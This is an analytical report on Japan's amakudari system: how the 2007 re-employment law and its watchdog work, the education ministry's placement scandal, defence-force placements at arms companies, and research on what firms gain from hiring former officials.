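The prospect of a later job also kept younger officials in government. A Nippon.com article quotes an official in his thirties who called pay at his age "miserable" and the later job the "last alluring 'carrot'". A senior finance ministry official might hope to run a regional bank and later the Tokyo Stock Exchange, collecting retirement allowances worth hundreds of millions of yen (millions of dollars) along the way. The Japanese call moving from one such post to the next *watari*, or "migration".

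Employers sometimes hired retired officials for their knowledge, but Kato thinks they more often hoped for something from the government in return, and points out that declining industries were a main destination. Successful companies hired retired officials too. In 2015 the president and chairman of the Bank of Yokohama, one of the largest regional banks, were both former top finance ministry officials, while most of its other directors had spent their whole careers at the bank. Jones gives this as an example of amakudari and does not allege that the bank received favours.

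Checks on individual officials can miss such exchanges, because any favour may come years after the hiring, from a colleague who wants to keep the post open for the next retiree. Officials also keep their ties to the ministry after they retire. Shigeaki Koga, a former official at METI, the economy and trade ministry, wrote that "METI bureaucrats who quit are still METI people" (Jones's translation).

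The ministry can also push retirees onto organisations that don't want them. A company may worry that turning away a ministry's candidate will put its next permit or subsidy at risk. If it hires the retiree for that reason, it is paying to solve the ministry's staffing problem. Kato regards these imposed placements as the bad kind of amakudari, though he doubts that a law can easily separate them from useful moves.

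### What the 2007 law changed

Under the old rule, officials needed permission from the National Personnel Authority, which oversees civil service employment, before joining a company that had dealt closely with their ministry. The requirement lasted for two years after they left. It did not stop the ministry from arranging the job.

The reform dropped this requirement and introduced three bans, which a notice to private universities, *国家公務員の再就職等規制にご協力を*, summarises as follows:

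- Serving officials may not ask an employer to hire a colleague or former colleague, or give it information about one for that purpose.
- Serving officials may not seek work from an organisation that has an interest in their duties, such as a party to a contract they handle.
- Former officials who have taken a new job may not press their old office for favourable treatment of their employer's contracts or of official decisions about it, in principle for two years after leaving.

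The notice also states that taking a job with a company after leaving is not forbidden. Officials who regulated a company can therefore join it soon after retiring, provided that they did not approach it while in office and no serving colleague helped them. Japan is now more lenient here than France, where such a move can be a crime within three years of leaving office. However, Japan bans ministries from helping to arrange these jobs, while Britain and France largely do not. The French defence ministry's career service, which introduces generals to company executives, would probably be illegal in a Japanese civilian ministry.

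The bans cover even ordinary conversations. In one example from *国家公務員・元国家公務員の再就職ルールにご協力ください*, a leaflet for employers by Japan's Re-employment Surveillance Commission, a company with an interest in an official's work asks when he will retire. If he answers that he leaves in March and has nothing settled yet, he may be breaking the law, because he has offered information about himself. An official may also break the law by recommending a colleague when a company asks whether he knows "anyone good".

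Members of the commission have read the rules broadly. According to its July 2025 minutes (再就職等監視委員会), even remarks during an official's farewell visits might lead to a violation, and officials should be careful about mentioning a colleague's retirement after newspapers have reported it. The July 2026 minutes record the view that officials who misjudge a conflict because they failed to check for one should still be held in violation.

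The rules also have gaps. Hiromichi Endo, a former education ministry official, told Nippon.com that the ban on seeking work depended only on an official's most recent post. If so, someone who regulated banks for five years and then spent a few months in another office could approach those banks while still in government. The ban on arranging jobs does not cover posts in international organisations, local government or the state itself, according to the text of the Act quoted in an amendment bill from the opposition party 民進党, *国家公務員法の一部を改正する法律案 新旧対照条文*.

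Some of the most powerful people in government are outside these bans altogether, because they belong to the "special service" and the Act's rules on later jobs apply to the regular civil service. The Cabinet Secretariat's *特別職国家公務員の再就職状況の公表について* (2025) lists several of them:

- Hiroaki Takizawa, the director of cabinet intelligence until June 2023, became an adviser to a security company the following April.
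- Takashi Murata, who managed the government's response to crises, became an adviser to Toyota three months after leaving.
- Takashi Shimada, a secretary to the prime minister, became president of a consulting company the next day.

In the year to March 2025, 28 special-service officials took new jobs, 19 of them at companies, according to a Cabinet Secretariat summary (内閣官房, 2025). The government publishes only where people went and when. The armed forces have separate rules and figures.

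### The watchdog and the official job centre

The reform also created two bodies inside Japan's Cabinet Office, one to police the bans and the other to help officials find work lawfully.

The prime minister appoints the chair and four other members of the Re-employment Surveillance Commission (再就職等監視委員会) for three years, with the consent of both houses of parliament. Former officials may not serve on it, with a few exceptions, such as prosecutors and academics from the old national universities. The current chair used to head the Tokyo Family Court. In France, most of the people who review generals' moves to private employers come from the armed forces or the defence ministry.

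The commission first met in March 2012, more than three years after the bans took effect, so the rules had no working watchdog until then.

Officials must report any future job they accept before leaving office. Managers must also report jobs they take in the two years after leaving. The commission checks every manager's filing and can question the manager, the old ministry and the new employer. It also collects press reports and runs a hotline that accepts anonymous tips.

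If the commission suspects a violation, the ministry normally investigates its own staff, under the commission's supervision, and decides on discipline. The commission can join the investigation, or take it over when the ministry clearly could not be objective. The power to take over matters most, because the personnel division may be the suspect in a case of organised placement. But the commission has only ten inspectors, eight of them part-time, and a secretariat of 15.

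The placement centre was supposed to replace the ministries' own efforts, and its staff are exempt from the ban on arranging jobs. According to its annual report, the centre opened on 31 December 2008 and at first found jobs for officials whom ministries had urged to retire. In September 2009 the new prime minister, Yukio Hatoyama, limited this service to people who lose their posts through reorganisation, and the centre has not placed anyone directly since the 2010 fiscal year, which began in April 2010 (内閣府官民人材交流センター, 2025).

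The remaining help is more modest. Since 2013 a private outplacement firm has helped officials who volunteer for early retirement, and in 2019 the centre began matching job-seekers with vacancies, now through a website. In the year to March 2025 the site listed 3,522 job-seekers and 1,166 vacancies, and 84 people found work through it, while another 34 did so with the outplacement firm's help. Only 59 of these 118 people had held managerial posts, whereas managers reported well over a thousand new jobs the following year, so most managers evidently find work some other way.

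### The education ministry's go-between

The biggest known breach of the law came to light after Waseda University, a private university in Tokyo, hired an education ministry official almost as soon as he retired. The commission investigated and uncovered a placement system. Some of the officials involved apparently conspired to mislead the commission, according to Kato. The education minister, Hirokazu Matsuno, apologised at a news conference on 20 January 2017.

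The ministry's final report, on 30 March, identified 62 illegal acts. According to the Nippon.com article, which cites the Mainichi newspaper, 40 of them involved Kazuo Shimanuki, a former member of the ministry's personnel division who had retired in 2009. Shimanuki repeatedly found posts for departing officials at universities, foundations and companies. In other cases the personnel division found the posts itself. The ministry disciplined 43 people, including the vice-minister, Kihei Maekawa.

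Shimanuki was useful because the ban on arranging jobs applied only to serving officials. As a retiree, he could telephone a university, describe a candidate and ask about vacancies without breaking the ban. Serving officials could deal with him instead of the university, which left less evidence of what they were doing. The 40 acts presumably counted as violations because serving officials had taken part, for instance by supplying names. If Shimanuki had relied only on what old friends about to retire told him, it is not clear that anyone would have broken the law.

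The Nippon.com article reports a more innocent explanation from a former member of the personnel division. The national universities had belonged to the ministry until April 2004, so sending an official to one was an ordinary transfer. The division kept making these transfers after the universities became separate corporations, and it treated private universities the same way. According to him, nobody in the ministry thought of this as amakudari. Habit may explain how the practice survived the change in the universities' status, but not why some officials tried to mislead the investigators if they believed they were acting lawfully.

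The universities had their own reasons to take part, since they faced falling enrolment and depended on the ministry's goodwill. Kato thinks the ministry's higher education reforms had also led them to compete for closer ties with it. He notes that the number of former officials in academic posts had risen since those reforms began in the 1990s.

Opposition parties responded with a bill to extend the ban to former officials. It does not appear to have become law, and the commission's leaflet describes the ban as one on serving officials. Extending the ban would have closed the gap that Shimanuki used, but on a strict reading it would also have stopped a retired official from telling a friend in business that a former colleague is good at her job.

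### Recent jobs and recent violations

Japan's Cabinet Secretariat publishes managers' new jobs every quarter. The figures below come from its tables for April to June 2025 (内閣官房, 2025), July to September (内閣官房, 2025), October to December (内閣官房, 2026) and January to March 2026 (内閣官房, 2026).

| Quarter | Agreed while in office | Board posts at public agencies and similar bodies | Other jobs after leaving | Total |
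|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 31 | 5 | 391 | 427 |
| July–September 2025 | 9 | 1 | 544 | 554 |
| October–December 2025 | 8 | 0 | 445 | 453 |
| January–March 2026 | 174 | 1 | 138 | 313 |
| Whole year | 222 | 7 | 1,518 | 1,747 |

Officials reported agreeing to only about 13% of the jobs while still in office. If that is accurate, most managers now leave without a firm offer, whereas under the old system the personnel division had a place waiting for them. But the figure relies on what officials choose to report. Someone who reached an understanding with an employer before leaving and signed the contract afterward has an obvious reason to mention only the contract. The commission has stressed that officials need to describe accurately how they got their jobs.

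From its creation in March 2012 to March 2026, the commission found violations in 31 cases. It found two of them in the last year of that period, when it checked about 1,800 new jobs.

One of the two cases was at the Patent Office. An official at section-head level gave details about himself to an organisation with a stake in his work and asked about a post there. Two more senior officials, one at bureau-chief level, separately gave it information about him to help him get the post. All three were still in office at the time. In the other case, a section head at the health ministry sought a job from an organisation with a stake in his work.

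The Patent Office case is more troubling, because two superiors helped a junior colleague get a job, much as they might have done before the reform. But it involved only one candidate, and the commission's summary does not describe an organised scheme like the education ministry's.

Thirty-one cases in 14 years is a small number, but it is a poor measure of how many violations took place. The commission learned of some early cases only because someone talked or a move looked suspicious, and private recommendations don't appear in filings. Another problem is that some officials don't know about the rules. About 70% of those who took the commission's standard training course in the year to March 2026 already knew about them, but among junior staff only about half did.

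### Did the practice end or change form?

Kato expected amakudari to survive any ban that left its causes in place. Officials would still need a second job and employers would still want the government's favour, so they would find a way round each new rule. He conceded that very strict laws might work, but they would also prevent moves between government and business that would benefit everyone. He proposed letting officials stay until about 65, at a rank and salary that matched their seniority, and training more of them as specialists whom employers would want for their skills.

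Jones suggests that some of Japan's legal professions serve as a retirement plan for lower-ranking officials. The placement centre's results fit this idea. In the year to March 2025, 12 of the 13 tax officials who found work through its website joined firms of tax accountants, and several Patent Office judges joined patent firms. Such firms need these officials' expertise, and nobody has to arrange the jobs for them. The firms may still value them partly for knowing how their former colleagues think.

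The same list contains a case closer to the traditional pattern. Six managers from the Forestry Agency, all aged 60, retired on 31 March 2024 and started work at the same forestry foundation on 1 July, in offices from Hokkaido to Osaka. Six recruits from one agency on one day look more like a regular intake of retirees than six separate job searches, although the foundation hired them through the official site and may simply need people who have managed forests.

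There is a good case that the law stopped the worst part of amakudari. The Nippon.com article describes the education ministry as an exception at a time when other ministries were complying, and recalls officials at the finance and trade ministries turning pale when they realised what the restrictions would mean for them. Many ministries also raised the age at which officials could become vice-minister and let senior staff retire later, as Kato acknowledged, and one reportedly had to create new offices to give its over-60s something to do. Ministries would have had less need to make these changes if they could still have placed people as easily as before.

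The education ministry's use of a go-between supports both views, because it shows that a determined ministry could keep placing its staff for years but could no longer do so openly. An employer that does not want a ministry's retiree can now report the request as a violation, whereas before it could only refuse and hope there were no consequences. That protection matters most to organisations that depend on a ministry for money or permits. The law has done less about retirees whom employers are happy to take, and it removed the only check on where retirees went when it dropped the old two-year permission rule.

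The career system behind amakudari is still under reform. In 2007 parliament banned ministries from finding jobs for officials pushed out by a personnel system based on year of entry. In August 2025 the National Personnel Authority (人事院, 2025) called for a new system based on ability. Some of the pressure for moves to private employers now comes from the employers themselves. At the commission's meeting that month (再就職等監視委員会), members heard a warning that staff cuts had left some fields of government short of experienced administrators. Companies that want such people may recruit more aggressively, tempting officials to discuss jobs before they leave.

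## Why does Japan still help retired officers into defence companies?

Japan bans its ministries from finding jobs for departing officials, but it makes an exception for most members of its armed forces, the Self-Defense Forces. Defence ministry staff help departing members find civilian work, some of it at arms companies. The exception does not cover generals and admirals, but many of them join the same companies.

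### A career that ends at 56

Sergeants must retire at 55 or 56, captains at 56, majors and lieutenant colonels at 57, colonels at 58 and most generals at 60, according to 日本時事新聞's *若年定年の自衛官、65歳まで国が再就職を援助 省令案で意見募集、来年1月施行へ* (2026). The limit for regular civil servants is 65. The ministry plans to raise the age for every rank by two years between 2028 and 2032, but most people will still have to retire several years before their pension starts at 65.

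Officers' income drops steeply when they retire. The ministry's 2026 white paper, quoted by 日本時事新聞, puts typical earnings after retirement at a little over 70% of final pay, falling by roughly another 30% at 60. Someone who earned ¥8 million a year in uniform could expect a little under ¥6 million at first and about ¥4 million from 60. The state also pays early retirees a special benefit, which it is increasing in stages until 2028.

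The other reason for the help is recruitment, because young people deciding whether to join the forces have reason to ask what work they will find after retiring at 56. The forces wanted about 20,000 recruits in the year to March 2024 and got about 10,000, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Policy Recommendation on Enhancing the Foundation for Human Resource Base* (2025). Most of the panel that wrote it were retired officers and officials, several of them now company advisers, but the shortage is not in doubt. By March 2025 the forces had filled 89.1% of their 247,154 posts, down from 94.1% four years earlier, according to Asia News Network's *Japan’s defence ministry to extend reemployment support for SDF personnel* (2026).

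Recruitment has since improved a little. The forces took on 11,177 people in the year to March 2026, 1,453 more than the year before, according to J-CAST ニュース's *小泉防衛相、自衛官らの採用3年ぶり1万人超をX報告 「増加の要因」説明し感謝を伝える* (2026). The government had also raised allowances, so it is hard to tell how much the promise of a second career contributed.

All this justifies helping people find work, but not necessarily at arms companies. In the year to March 2025, employers offered about seven openings for each retiring career member (33,222 for 4,767 people), according to the annual report of the Self-Defense Forces placement association (自衛隊援護協会), the foundation that matches retirees with employers. The association warns that the openings often don't fit the region, pay or kind of work that people want. Even so, the ministry could probably find jobs for most of its retirees without placing them at arms companies.

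### What the help consists of

Each service has placement staff, who work with the association. They collect vacancies, advise on applications and interviews, and arrange vocational training. In the year to March 2026, 4,062 early retirees asked for help and 4,027 of them found jobs.

Many of these jobs are modest. The ministry's placement results for the year to March 2025 cover 3,516 people, of whom only 511 ranked as major or above. One major became a caretaker at a private school foundation, and a colonel went to run a city's emergency management department. Other officers joined a furniture maker, an estate agent and the sales staff of a banqueting hall owned by the Meiji Shrine.

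In December 2024 a group of ministers chaired by the prime minister adopted a policy to widen the range of employers for retired personnel. The defence minister, Gen Nakatani, named railways, telecommunications, fire services and their equipment suppliers, and local governments' disaster departments as the first targets (Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, March 7, 2025*, 2025). He did not name the arms industry. By March 2026, local governments employed 692 retired personnel in disaster and crisis management.

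The forces also rehire some of their own retirees, on one-year contracts renewable until they reach 65. About 1,300 people now work this way, up from 30 when the scheme began in fiscal 2001 (Takedazu and Mizota, 2025, *Japan's self-defence forces personnel continue to work after retirement age*). One is a 57-year-old former fighter pilot who trains cadets, which keeps his experience in the forces without giving a contractor a contact.

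At present the ministry helps people find work only once, when they retire. A law promulgated on 3 July 2026 extends the help until they turn 65, so a former sergeant who leaves his first civilian job at 60 will be able to apply again. The ministry had meant to wait until the 2028 fiscal year or later but brought the change forward because of the staff shortage. It took comments on the detailed rules until 4 December 2026 and plans to start the extended help on 1 January 2027. Generals remain excluded, as do people who leave in their twenties or thirties after a fixed term.

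The extension will make later placements harder for the public to trace, a weakness that has attracted little attention. When the ministry places an officer ranked major or above at retirement, it must publish the officer's name and new employer. For later placements it will publish only the number of people helped, according to 日本時事新聞, although its internal reports will break the figures down by rank and industry. Former managers must report new jobs themselves, but only for two years after leaving. If a colonel retires at 58 and the ministry helps him join an arms company at 61, he will be counted in the published total without his name or new employer.

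### The rules in the Self-Defense Forces Act

Twenty years ago the government arranged these jobs openly and then approved them. The Japan Times reported that in 2005 the defence chief approved private jobs for 106 former senior officials, and that the Defense Agency (now the Defense Ministry) said it had "mediated" the offers. The chiefs of staff approved jobs for about 746 others.

The ministry issued a circular against arranging jobs in October 2009, a year after the civil service ban took effect. The Self-Defense Forces Act did not apply the three civil service bans to the armed forces until October 2015. In January 2018 the ministry expanded the reports that people must file to include when they first approached the employer, what duties they had between then and leaving, and who else helped them, according to 防衛省's *ご注意ください！平成30年１月から、自衛隊法に基づく再就職の届出で記載する事項が増えます*.

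Approval is now for approaching a company about a job while still serving, not for taking the job. The rules apply differently depending on rank, according to the ministry's guide for staff (2022) and a Cabinet Office summary.

| Group | Can ministry staff find them a job? | Who must approve an approach to a company they deal with? | Who monitors them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generals, admirals and civilian officials | No | Re-employment Surveillance Commission (junior civilians need no approval) | The same commission, in the Cabinet Office |
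| Majors to colonels | Yes | Defence ministry | A personnel council in the ministry |
| Captains and below | Yes | Nobody | The same council |

The placement staff may not put someone into a company that he or she deals with at work, but this covers only the person's own current duties, such as handling the company's contracts or permits. In 2024, with the ministry's help, the commander of a naval air squadron agreed to join Kawasaki Heavy Industries, which makes patrol aircraft, five weeks before he left the navy. He started the day after his service ended. The rules allow this because commanding a squadron does not normally involve negotiating with manufacturers.

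The lobbying ban normally lasts two years and also covers requests for unpublished information. It has no time limit for contracts that former personnel decided themselves, and for the most senior officials it covers the whole body they worked in. Former personnel may still take part in open tenders and carry out existing contracts. Anyone who breaks the ban faces a fine of at most ¥100,000 (several hundred dollars), unless they ask for something improper, in which case they can be imprisoned.

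As in the civil service, a retiree may still introduce a departing colleague to a company, as long as no serving member other than the designated placement staff takes part.

Monitoring is also divided awkwardly. The ministry's own council monitors the colonels and majors the ministry finds jobs for, while an outside commission monitors the generals, whom the ministry is not allowed to help.

### The placement office that helped generals anyway

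The guide describes three breaches, all involving placement staff. In the most serious, the army's placement office ran a system in which staff asked generals about their retirement plans, passed details about them to companies, and carried the companies' requests back. Two successive heads of the office and their staff gave companies such information 26 times. The ministry suspended the first head for 30 days and two of the staff for 10 days each, and reprimanded the second head and another member of staff. It gave milder warnings to six of their predecessors, who had broken the 2009 circular.

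The head of the navy's placement office gave a company a retired admiral's CV and arranged the interview. The office head lost a tenth of his pay for three months. In the third case, an army placement officer found a man at the supply headquarters a job with a company the man dealt with. The officer gave the company a timetable designed to make it look as if the man had applied only after retiring.

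These officers already had a list of willing employers and a duty to find jobs for colonels. They could lawfully recommend a colonel to a company, but recommending a general to the same company was illegal. France has a career-change service specifically for generals, so it does not have to enforce this distinction.

According to official records, Japanese generals now find their own jobs. 内閣官房・防衛省's *自衛隊法第65条の11第６項の規定に基づく自衛隊員の再就職状況の公表について* (2025), the official list of former managers' jobs for the year to March 2025, records no ministry help for them. Six generals and admirals who left on 28 March 2024 all started at companies on 1 July, and all reported that they had not approached the employer before leaving. They may share a start date only because Japanese companies like to hire at the start of a quarter. But the lists rely on what people report, and the army's system ran for years before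 it was discovered.

### Counting the hires

No single series counts these moves from the 2000s to today. Three of the older counts come from Japan Press Weekly, which carries news from the Communist Party's paper *Akahata*: *475 ex-defense bureaucrats parachuting into 15 major arms firms* (2007), *64 retiring defense bureaucrats parachute into top 10 weapons manufacturers in 2014* (2015) and *Ex-SDF officers parachute into positions with major defense contractors* (2017). The last two attribute their figures to the defence ministry. The recent numbers come from official lists, including one from the Cabinet Secretariat and defence ministry for the year to March 2024 and the ministry's four quarterly reports for April 2025 to March 2026.

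| Period | Number | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 106 | Senior officials who took private jobs within two years of retiring; 42 joined the top 20 contractors |
| April 2006 | 475 | Everyone from the ministry then holding a post at the top 15 contractors, whenever they had joined |
| 2014 | 64 | Former ministry and forces personnel who joined the top 10 contractors that year |
| Year to March 2024 | 147 | Former managers' reports of jobs at companies of any kind |
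| Year to March 2025 | 109 | As above |
| Year to March 2026 | 119 | As above, adding the four quarterly reports |

Only the last three rows are comparable. The number fell after the first of these three, perhaps because the forces began raising retirement ages in October 2023, which delayed some departures. The three rows count reports rather than people, and one hospital director filed eight in a year, mostly for part-time medical posts.

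Japan Press Weekly also wrote that nearly 700 retired officers obtained executive posts at major arms firms in 2015. That is hard to believe, since the three manufacturers for which it gives numbers account for only 40. The figure is close to the 746 lower-level approvals of 2005, which covered private companies in general, so it probably covers more than arms firms too.

The best older figures for a single company are for Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, the largest contractor, which took on 20 people in 2012, 21 in 2013, 28 in 2014 and 24 in 2015. The official list for the year to March 2025 shows three, but it covers only managers, roughly colonels and above, so this does not prove that the company is hiring fewer people.

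That list shows six jobs at Kawasaki Heavy Industries, three at the electronics company NEC and two at Mitsubishi Electric. With the three at Mitsubishi Heavy, that makes 14, and the ministry reported helping with only four. Most of the moves critics worry about therefore happen outside the placement system, so abolishing it would not stop them.

Three of Kawasaki's six recruits came from the ministry's procurement agency. Hideki Tsuchimoto, who headed the agency until July 2023, became an adviser to Kawasaki in April 2024 and took three other posts that year. The agency's chief technology official and an official in charge of buying ships also joined the company, each within about six months of leaving. Japan required them to report the job and refrain from lobbying, whereas in France any of them who had recently dealt with Kawasaki's contracts would have risked prosecution.

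### The Henoko contracts

Japan is building a base at Henoko, in Okinawa, for the US Marines to replace their air station at Futenma. The seabed at Henoko is soft, and in January 2019 a joint venture of seven companies completed a report for the defence ministry on how to strengthen it. Ryukyu Shimpo (2019) found that three of the seven had hired former ministry staff into senior positions over the previous decade. Nippon Koei had hired four people, Fukken Engineering two and Idea one. Between the 2012 and 2018 fiscal years, the ministry gave these three consultancies 34 contracts, worth about ¥1.12 billion in total.

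The defence minister, Takeshi Iwaya, replied that the hiring had followed the law, and Ryukyu Shimpo reported no breach. It wrote that companies employ such people to give a stamp of approval to projects the ministry wants. It did not show that any of the seven had influenced the seabed report, or establish whether the hires came before or after the contracts.

Seven is also a minimum, because the duty to report ends after two years. A ministry engineer who spent 25 months at a university before joining one of the consultancies would not have appeared in the count. An earlier disclosure, in January 2016, suggests that the links were wider. It showed that at least 14 of the 65 companies with Henoko contracts over a two-year period had hired former ministry or forces personnel.

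According to The Japan Times, the government once considered a five-year wait before staff of the Defense Facilities Administration Agency, which handled military construction, could seek jobs at building firms they had overseen. The current Act does not require one.

### Do the hires win contracts?

Japan Press Weekly argued in 2007 that the more retired officials a company employs, the more contracts it wins. The arms trader Yamada Corporation, criticised that year for entertaining the ministry's former top official, had also given executive posts to 13 retired defence officials, according to Japan Press Service's *13 former defense officials get positions in Yamada Corp*. When the Defense Agency published the 2005 figures, it said that retirees "natural[ly]" went to established contractors, where they could use their expertise.

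Japan Press Weekly's own numbers fit the second explanation at least as well. Mitsubishi Heavy had ¥316.5 billion in contracts in 2013 and hired 28 people the next year, or one for every ¥11 billion. Mitsubishi Electric had ¥104 billion and hired ten, or one for every ¥10 billion. Hiring in proportion to defence business would produce similar figures. In 2015 Kawasaki won the largest single contract, ¥207 billion for 20 patrol aircraft, though it had six recruits and Mitsubishi Heavy had 24.

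Political decisions can also bring a company far more money than a few advisers are likely to. Mitsubishi Heavy's orders rose 4.6-fold from 2022 to 2023, after the government decided to increase five-year defence spending by 60%, according to Tansa's *Relationships between Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and Liberal Democratic Party* (2025). Critics point out that the company also donates to the ruling party and that its chairman sat on a government defence panel. If the company has undue influence, retired officers are only one possible source of it.

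Expertise does not explain all the hiring, however. In the year to March 2025 former managers reported 19 jobs at insurance companies, more than at the four big contractors combined. Insurers have little use for military expertise. Two of the three people who joined Meiji Yasuda Life had the title of adviser for the defence ministry, and they presumably help to sell policies to its staff. If insurers hire former officials for their contacts, arms makers may well do so too.

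Contract totals are a poor test of favouritism in this industry. Ten companies received 62.5% of the ministry's procurement spending in 2013, and some equipment may have only one realistic domestic supplier. An official who wanted to please that supplier could do little to help it win, but could accept a higher price, as Druyun did for Boeing, or a looser specification.

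## Do these rules change behaviour, and what do they cost?

Britain, France and Japan restrict different things, so their statistics are hard to compare. The table shows the rules as of late 2026.

| | Britain | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Former ministers and Crown servants; lower grades apply only in set circumstances | Former ministers and public officials | Regular civil servants, but not "special service" staff such as the prime minister's secretaries |
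| Who decides | Prime minister or old department for officials; former ministers must follow an adviser's view | High Authority for about 15,000 sensitive posts; the employer for the rest | Nobody approves a job found after leaving; a commission polices the bans |
| Legally binding | No | Yes | Yes |
| Length | Up to 2 years | 3 years, or 5 for the foreign-influence check | 2 years for lobbying; no wait before starting a job |
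| Share refused | No overall figure; none of 106 requests to the Ministry of Defence over three years | 4.9% of departures in 2025 | None, since officials need no permission after leaving |
| Checks afterwards | Very few on individuals; audits of departments since April 2026 | Searches of public sources; no right to question the new employer | Commission checks managers' reported jobs and can question employers |
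| Penalties | Published criticism; some former ministers must repay severance | Pension cuts, loss of a public contract job, prosecution | Mainly workplace discipline |
| Publication | Advice on senior cases, once the person announces or starts the job | Some opinions, but few refusals in full | Managers' new jobs, every quarter |
| Armed forces | Ministry of Defence decides, apparently alone | Minister decides after hearing a commission | Ministry finds jobs for ranks below general; generals must find their own |

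### What a refusal rate leaves out

France's low refusal rate and the British defence ministry's approval of every request do not show whether the rules work. Reviewers will refuse few jobs if most are harmless, and most of the British roles that Transparency International UK examined did not overlap with the person's government brief. Refusals will also be rare if officials drop risky plans before applying, as the Cour des comptes found some French officials do, or if reviewers are lenient.

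These explanations are hard to tell apart in the French figures. According to the Cour des comptes, refusals made up 7% of the High Authority's opinions in 2023. In 2025 the share was 3%, although the criminal and ethical tests were the same. Officials may have learned which jobs to avoid, or the High Authority may have become more tolerant.

To find out whether a rule works, researchers need to compare officials it covers with similar officials it doesn't. Few studies of the revolving door do this. Most are about whether companies gain from hiring former officials, or whether officials favour future employers while still in office. Either can happen without the other, so evidence on one doesn't settle the other.

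### What employers gain

Much of the best evidence on employers' gains comes from Japan. Asai, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2021), in *Regulatory capture in public procurement*, found that firms won more government contracts when they hired officials. They compared each firm with itself at different dates, so lasting differences between firms, such as size, cannot explain the result. An early draft, which looked at construction projects, estimated that a firm's probability of winning a contract rose by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points, from a base of roughly 11%. The main weakness is that a firm may hire an official as part of a plan to pursue more public work, in which case it would have won more contracts anyway.

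Asai and colleagues also concluded that the officials' organisations took part in the exchange, and that it was not a private bargain between one official and one firm. This fits the usual account of amakudari. A lobbying ban might not stop such an exchange, because the retiree does not have to ask for anything.

Incerti (2025), in *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door*, covers more of the government. He collected the first job of every former civil servant who reported one between 2009 and 2019, about 12,400 jobs, and tested for three kinds of benefit.

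The first was government loans. Incerti matched each company that hired an official with similar companies that had not, and compared how their borrowing changed. Two to three years after the hire, the companies that hired an official held about ¥3 billion (roughly $20 million) more in government loans than their matches. The gap had closed by the fifth year. Only hires from the finance and economy ministries made a detectable difference.

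This result is fairly fragile. When Incerti matched companies on the two years before the hire instead of one, the overall pattern was similar but no longer statistically significant. For the two economic ministries, the increase in the year of the hire remained. Matching also cannot account for companies' intentions. A company that expects to need a government loan has a reason to hire a finance ministry official beforehand, whether or not he helps to get it.

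Incerti then looked at share prices on the day Japan's main business newspaper reported that a company had hired a vice-minister or assistant vice-minister. Prices rose by about 2.2% more than the market when the official became an adviser, manager or executive, but hardly moved when he became a board director. Investors apparently valued officials who would work for the company more than those who would oversee it. The first group had only 25 hires and the second 19, and share prices reflect what investors expect, not what the company later receives.

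About half of the officials went to nonprofit or public bodies, many of which depended on government money. Incerti examined some 25,000 contracts and subsidies to nonprofits. When a nonprofit had a former official as a director, the contracts it negotiated without competition were worth about ¥50 million more. The amounts also departed from Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many naturally occurring sets of figures. Accountants use it to look for manipulation. Contracts awarded by competitive bidding fitted the law closely. Unusual digit patterns can have innocent causes, such as standard contract sizes, and Incerti had no data for matching nonprofits by size or finances.

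Research on France points the other way. *The Cost of Political Connections* (Schoar, 2018) summarises her work with Marianne Bertrand, Francis Kramarz and David Thesmar on listed French companies from 1987 to 2002. Former civil servants made up 11% of chief executives but ran companies holding more than 60% of the assets. The researchers compared hiring and plant closures in election and non-election years, and in safe and closely fought areas. Companies with politically connected chief executives created more jobs in election years, especially in contested cities, which helped the politicians in office there.

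The companies got little in return. They received no significantly larger local subsidies or tax breaks, and those with more of their staff in contested cities were less profitable. Profitability also fell when a connected chief executive took over, according to the abstract of *The Cost of Political Connections*. The study did not measure public contracts or favourable regulation, which might bring larger gains, and its data end long before France set up the High Authority. But it undermines the assumption that any company hiring from government must be getting favours from the state. Chief executives may also prefer to hire people they already know. Kramarz and Thesmar, in *Social networks in the boardroom*, found that networks of former senior civil servants were the most active in shaping who sat on French boards, and that such networks harmed the way companies were run.

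The British research is mostly about who gets hired. *Politics in the Boardroom* (Gonzalez Bailon, Jennings and Lodge, 2013) studied the characteristics of former MPs, ministers and civil servants who obtained board seats, using data on directors and their pay at more than 700 companies on the London Stock Exchange. Data on appointments can show which former officials companies want, but not what the companies got from them.

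Hiring former officials can benefit a company without harming the public. Incerti cites a Brazilian study by Barbosa and Straub in which medical suppliers that had hired former officials offered the government lower prices. Former officials may give a supplier useful connections, but their knowledge of how a ministry buys things may also help it make a cheaper bid.

### Favours done while in office

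Some of the most direct evidence comes from criminal cases. Japan's public highway corporation made its bidders rig their bids so that its retirees would get jobs, according to UNAFEI, a UN-affiliated institute in Tokyo that trains criminal justice officials. Two of the corporation's executives received suspended prison sentences, and the corporation demanded about ¥8.7 billion in compensation from them and the companies. Court cases are better evidence of motive than statistics, but they don't show how common the behaviour is. Officials also don't always rig bids to get jobs. *Collusion between public procurers and suppliers* (2016) argues from a simple economic model and Japanese cases that some do it because they fear the project will fail if an unknown firm wins.

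Researchers have argued for decades over whether amakudari weakened Japan's bank supervision. In *Monitoring the Monitors*, van Rixtel and Hassink (2002) studied retired finance ministry and central bank staff who joined the boards of private banks. More of them joined banks whose profits had fallen, and after they arrived, both profits and lending to risky industries rose. Van Rixtel and Hassink concluded that troubled banks were buying influence with the authorities. If the authorities had instead sent the retired officials to monitor weak banks, one would not expect these increases.

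Hotori (2016), in *The role of financial elites in banking supervision in Japan*, disagrees, at least about former heads of bank inspection. He traced the careers of all 49 heads of the finance ministry's inspection department from 1927 to 1998, and 26 of their counterparts at the central bank. Many of those who went to banks joined ones already in trouble, so the banks' later problems do not prove that the retirees were to blame. Hotori then examined three regional banks that had made a former inspection chief their president. All three expanded their lending more slowly than the regional average, and most were also more cautious on other measures.

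Three banks are a weak basis for overturning the earlier finding. Hotori also left out the smaller "regional banks II", which took more risks in the 1980s. Seven of the ministry's inspection chiefs had joined these banks, compared with two who had joined ordinary regional banks. An earlier study by Horiuchi and Shimizu, which Hotori discusses, covered more than 120 banks of both types and about 200 former officials. It found that banks with such officials took more risks. The larger samples therefore support the critics. Still, bank inspectors may have failed for a reason unrelated to jobs. Hotori cites research by Saito, who found that inspectors sometimes knew exactly how bad a bank's position was, but their superiors did not act because the government was optimistic about the economy.

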